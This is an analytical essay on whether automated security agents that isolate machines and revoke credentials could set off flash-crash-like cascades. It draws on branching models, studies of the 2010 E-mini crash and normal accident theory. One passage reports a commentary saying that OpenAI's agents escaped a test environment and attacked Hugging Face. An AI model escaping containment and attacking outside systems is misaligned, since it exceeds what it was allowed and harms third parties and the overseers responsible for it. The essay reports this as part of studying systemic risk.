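Suppose that in a security system, each isolation leads on average to 0.3 further isolations and 0.8 credential revocations, and each revocation leads to 0.3 further revocations and 0.8 isolations. Each action then leads to 1.1 others on average, so the cascade can grow. A team that counted only isolations would miss this, because it would find a gain of only 0.3.

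### What the model leaves out

The model treats q as fixed, but the two events in Virginia suggest that q may rise with the size of an incident. An agent that ignores one silent partner may respond when ten go silent together. The gain measured in small incidents could therefore be far lower than the gain in a large one.

It also gives every company the same number of partners. Suppose that 990 small companies have four partners each and ten large suppliers have 400 each. The average company has about eight partners, so with q at 0.02 the gain appears to be 0.16. But half of all connections lead to a large supplier, whose action causes eight responses on average, so the gain in a cascade that spreads along connections is about 4. Averaging over companies understates the risk because the large suppliers are only 1% of them.

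Other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. A company's partners often work with one another, so many of the agents that see a second action have already seen the first. The formula counts them as new each time. It also ignores time, so it cannot show whether people could step in.

Even with good records, the gain is hard to measure. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated it for the E-mini from more than 24 million price changes between 1998 and 2010. They assumed that each change briefly makes another more likely:

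λ(t) = μ + nβ Σ e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of price changes at time t, μ is the rate caused by outside news, and the sum covers all earlier changes at times tᵢ. The number β sets how quickly a change's influence fades, and n is the gain.

Measured this way, the gain rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. On 6 May 2010 it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the peak of the crash. In the simple model, this means each outside event went from causing about 3.6 price changes in total, including the first, to causing 20. The gain stayed within its normal range on 27 April 2010, when a cut in Greece's credit rating caused a comparable fall. This is evidence that the method detects more than heavy trading or falling prices.

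Filimonov and Sornette also found that the gain was unusually high by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, shortly before the fund began to sell. But the gain exceeds the level they called unusual 5% of the time, so an alarm set at that level would often sound on days without a crash.

In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud studied the same contract and found a gain close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They let the influence of each price change fade much more slowly and analysed two months at a time instead of half an hour or less. To explain the disagreement, they generated artificial data with a gain of exactly 1 and applied the earlier method to it. The method produced estimates below 1 that rose over the years. As trading became faster, more of the responses fell within the half-hour window, so the gain only appeared to rise.

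Hardiman and colleagues left open whether the 2010 reading was right. But if the gain was near 1 even in calm years, a value near 1 cannot by itself explain why the crash happened on 6 May. The gain in these studies is also estimated from rises and falls alike, so it measures how much activity triggers further activity, not how far prices will drop.

Two careful teams therefore reached different answers from a single exchange's data. A security team that traced responses for only half an hour would make the same kind of mistake, because it would miss every partner that disconnected the next morning.

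### Why a security cascade might be harder to start

Security has no common price that everyone watches. A change in the E-mini's price reaches thousands of traders at once, but when a company isolates a server, mainly its own partners notice. This is probably the most important difference from a market, because it limits k. Some shared services, however, provide something close to a common signal. All the subscribers to a threat feed see the same false entry, and all the customers of a login service notice when it stops. The objection is therefore strong for two companies that exchange inventory figures, but weak for thousands that depend on the same login provider.

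The number of partners may also grow. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to make networks larger, faster and more densely connected, and warn that gradual changes in connections can cause a sudden change in how the whole network behaves. The model has such a threshold at a gain of 1. If q stays at 0.02, the gain passes 1 when k passes 50, even though no agent has become more likely to respond.

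Most containment actions also stay inside one organisation. Quarantining a file on a laptop rarely affects anyone else. Reid and colleagues, who looked at AI agents in general and consulted Australian firms and startups among others, found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected their agents to each other's by design. The agents that dealt with outsiders usually had narrow tasks, such as answering customers' questions.

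Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another. By that definition, two security agents become linked when the systems they guard start to exchange data, even if neither owner knows about the other's agent. The distributor in the supply-chain example isolated only its own server, and the manufacturer still noticed. The number of outside systems that depend on a machine is a better guide to the risk than who owns it.

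Differences between products and settings also help, mainly by making it less likely that every agent responds to the same kind of event. They don't necessarily reduce the gain. If half of forty agents respond with probability 0.04 and the other half never respond, the gain is still 0.8. Different brands can also behave alike, as the copied designs in Virginia and the copied antivirus verdicts showed. Hammond and colleagues recommend diversifying the models agents use and monitoring agents for correlated behaviour, which would be more reliable than counting vendors.

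Human approval currently provides more protection than any of these differences. In Darktrace's survey, only 14% of security professionals let AI take some actions alone. If the other agents wait for approval, and each agent that can act alone responds with probability 0.03, the gain during the first few seconds is 40 × 0.14 × 0.03, or about 0.17. The survey covered only AI, so counting simple automated rules would raise that figure. Even so, a rapid cascade among AI agents at many companies seems unlikely today.

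People can make the same choices more slowly, though. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes a case at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with about 50 staff. In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the undersea cables that carried the firm's high-speed link to the United States. Its network provider had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not cut both.

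Tyler Capital's trading program ran on a server beside the exchange's computers in Illinois and was still working normally, but staff in London could no longer monitor it as closely as usual. They tried a slower monitoring tool, decided it was not good enough and withdrew the firm from the market. The decision took almost 30 minutes, and the cables were back in service about 12 hours later.

Experienced people made this decision carefully, and they still chose to disconnect because they lacked information. If many firms had relied on the same cables, the same caution could have led many of them to leave the market together. Human approval would therefore help most if the person could also find out why a partner had gone silent.

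Staff can also undo some containment actions easily. Unblocking an address takes a moment, whereas a trader who has sold shares must find somebody willing to sell them back. But this prevents a cascade only if the action ends before others respond to it. If the distributor's agent isolates the server for 20 seconds while it checks the backup schedule, and its partners wait 30 seconds before acting, nothing further happens. If they wait only ten seconds, they act before the isolation ends. Other actions are slow to reverse, like the ten-day cut between Salesforce and Salesloft's main platform.

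### Why it might be harder to stop

Nobody can pause all defenders at once. The E-mini halt applied to everyone trading the contract because it trades on one exchange, but containment happens on millions of machines with different owners. The nearest equivalent would be a security vendor switching off automatic containment for all its customers. Other vendors' agents would keep running, and an attacker might stage false alarms to get the protection switched off.

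A login provider could do something more limited, such as delaying mass revocations for five minutes unless a person confirms them, though a real intruder could use those five minutes.

Rules could also require the most important participants to stay connected. Min and Borch suggest reconsidering the rules for market makers, who may leave when the market most needs them. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement, for example, requires market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. Min and Borch accept that firms must still be able to withdraw in an emergency. A contract with a login provider could similarly allow it to cut off a customer but require it to give a reason and a contact number whenever it does.

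No authority could cancel the security agents' actions afterwards, either. On the evening of the 2010 crash, the stock exchanges canceled the most extreme trades, including some of Apple's shares at nearly $100,000 each, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. They could because a trade exists mainly as a record of who owes what. Restoring a revoked credential, however, does not restart a factory or fill the prescriptions that a pharmacy turned away, and each owner would have to restore its own connections.

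The missing records may be the most serious disadvantage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who was responsible, and the full explanation emerged only weeks later. Such disclosures are still largely voluntary. Although this was an intrusion rather than a containment action, it shows how little an organisation may learn about an automated action from its own records.

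The same commentary describes how security staff first built a way to share this kind of information. In November 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread to about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Researchers and system administrators, mostly strangers, worked out a response overnight. A coordination centre called CERT followed within weeks, but it started with only four part-time staff. Response teams in different countries took many more years to build trust in one another. A shared record of containment actions would probably also require trust that is difficult to build, because companies would have to reveal their mistakes to partners and competitors.

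Reid and colleagues' categories help identify who could arrange such a record. They separate agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that interact in the open with no common authority. The freight company could include logging and notice requirements in the terms of its login service, because every user has to accept those terms. Two companies that only share a cloud provider have no such agreement, so the provider, an industry body or a government would have to set any rules for them.

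Incentives are also a problem. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* points out that people become more careful about trusting an agent after it books them the wrong flight. They do so because they chose the agent and suffer from its mistake. When a security agent wrongly cuts off a supplier, much of the harm falls on the supplier and its other customers. The agent's owner may see only that a possible threat has gone, and so has little reason to look for a better setting.

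### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a different explanation for such failures after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argues in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, that some accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is complex interaction, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect. The second is tight coupling, meaning that events follow one another quickly, with little slack and few alternatives. Small failures can then combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they result naturally from how the system works, even if they are rare.

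A system can have one property without the other. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can delay a bad decision. A dam has tight coupling but simple interactions. A break puts people downstream in immediate danger, but its cause is clear.

At Three Mile Island, four small failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of them separately. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

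Security agents can fit this description well, since none of the agents in the supply chain can see how their instructions combine. Perrow's theory is about whether anyone could have predicted that the responses were possible, while the feedback gain counts them. The theory therefore better explains Amazon's empty address record, where two sensible rules interacted unexpectedly.

The theory also gives a reason to consider how safeguards interact before adding them. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that precautions can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. The trading pauses of 2010 are an example. A second security agent that watches the first might prevent some mistakes, but it could also isolate the first while the first is about to restore a connection.

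Perrow's most useful idea for security may be that tightly coupled systems and complex systems need decisions made in different places. Fast, tightly coupled systems need central decisions, because only people at the top can see the whole system in time. Complex systems need local decisions, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected event. A security cascade would need both, since stopping it might take a single order to every company, but only the distributor knows that the copying was a backup. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a related trade-off, in which decentralisation loosens coupling but adds complexity, and centralisation does the opposite. If forty firms share one login service, the arrangement is easy to understand, but one failure takes them all down. Giving each firm its own service prevents that, but few people could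 say how all forty fit together.

The theory can also explain why a dangerous system may run for years without a disaster. Perrow notes that the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as harmful as the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. None did comparable harm, because other necessary conditions, such as an unfavorable wind or a nearby population, were missing. A security cascade would likewise need a false positive at the wrong supplier, impatient partners and no spare capacity, all at once. The rarity of that combination is some comfort, but the absence of a well-documented cascade so far is weak evidence that one cannot happen.

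Perrow makes a related criticism of accident investigators, who tend to blame the conditions they find after an accident without checking how many plants had the same conditions and no accident. The comparison of 6 May 2010 with the orderly trading of 9 August 2011 was such a check. To judge whether a rule about silent partners is dangerous, a company would need to study the many nights when a partner went silent and nothing else happened.

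Whether the flash crash was a normal accident depends on how strictly one applies the term. Min and Borch, drawing on 189 interviews with people in the industry, argue that it was, because the market was complex and tightly coupled and its safeguards made the trouble worse. But Perrow excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. Selling $4.1 billion of futures through a program with no minimum price looks like an avoidable mistake too. The term fits the collapse in individual shares better, because that collapse came from many firms' sensible precautions.

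In Nautilus, Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall go further and argue that looking for the cause of the crash is the wrong approach. They compare the market to a sandpile, which grows steadily until one ordinary grain sets off an avalanche. On this view, the crash depended on the state of the market rather than on the particular trade that set it off. The evidence that a shortage of ordinary traders matters more than a large sale gives this idea some support. But only two single-day sales in the previous year had been as large as the one on 6 May, so the trigger was not ordinary. The comparison also gives no way to tell in advance when a market is ready to collapse. Knowing that its supply chain resembles a sandpile would give a company little to act on, unlike a finding that its partners respond too quickly.

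Normal accident theory has a similar weakness. It predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so almost any record is consistent with it. Min and Borch add that Perrow mostly studied systems as if they were separate from their surroundings, whereas trading firms constantly react to one another. This omission matters for security agents because the worrying interactions are between companies.

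A rival school studies high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which avoid serious accidents for long periods by paying close attention to small failures. Min and Borch think that trading firms should learn from them. They describe how Tyler Capital hired a law firm in 2018 to test the company with an imaginary market disaster. Tyler had to relax some of its own controls to make the disaster possible. Such an exercise would be more useful in security if it included several companies that share a supplier. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, which draws heavily on aerospace accidents, finds limitations in both schools and proposes analysing safety across the whole system.

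Perrow proposes abandoning systems that could cause a catastrophe, scaling them back, or redesigning them with simpler interactions and looser coupling. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses milder versions of these remedies for AI, including limits on autonomy, the speed of interactions and how far society integrates AI into important functions. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that a society may reasonably accept some accidents when a complete redesign would cost more, especially if it learns from them. Abandoning automatic containment would be hard to justify, since slow responses also let attackers steal data. Looser coupling is more practical. For example, a partner that stores an hour of inventory figures has no urgent reason to react when new ones stop arriving.

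### Choosing a case for each kind of agent

The router incidents are the best guide for agents that follow fixed rules, such as cutting off a partner after a certain number of failed logins. They most closely resemble the supply-chain example, and their evidence about damping is unusually clear. The Virginia case also shows the risk of many owners choosing the same limit.

An agent that isolates machines inside one company is more like the health checks at Amazon and Microsoft. Its owner can test for the same kind of overload without involving anyone else, by removing healthy machines one at a time and checking how the agent classifies the rest.

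Agents that act on outside information, such as a threat feed or an antivirus verdict, should be compared with the cases of the false AP report and the copied verdicts of 2010. Their main weakness is that they rely on a shared source, and a low feedback gain does little to protect them if that source is wrong.

The flash crash is most useful for understanding agents with permission to disconnect partners, and the trading firms' withdrawal is the relevant part. The fund's selling program illustrates a narrower risk, an agent that acts faster as alerts increase. Change Healthcare and Drift are much better evidence of what a disconnected company would go through afterwards, which neither part of the crash shows.

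The forced closures on cryptocurrency exchanges are a closer match for a large provider that cuts off customers to protect its own capacity. A gain measured at one provider could be as misleading as one measured at a single exchange.

No past incident is a good guide to agents that use a language model to make decisions. Anthropic's experiment with three coding agents is the nearest evidence, and its results varied greatly between models. Companies would therefore need to repeat their tests whenever a vendor replaced the model, even if the written rules stayed the same.
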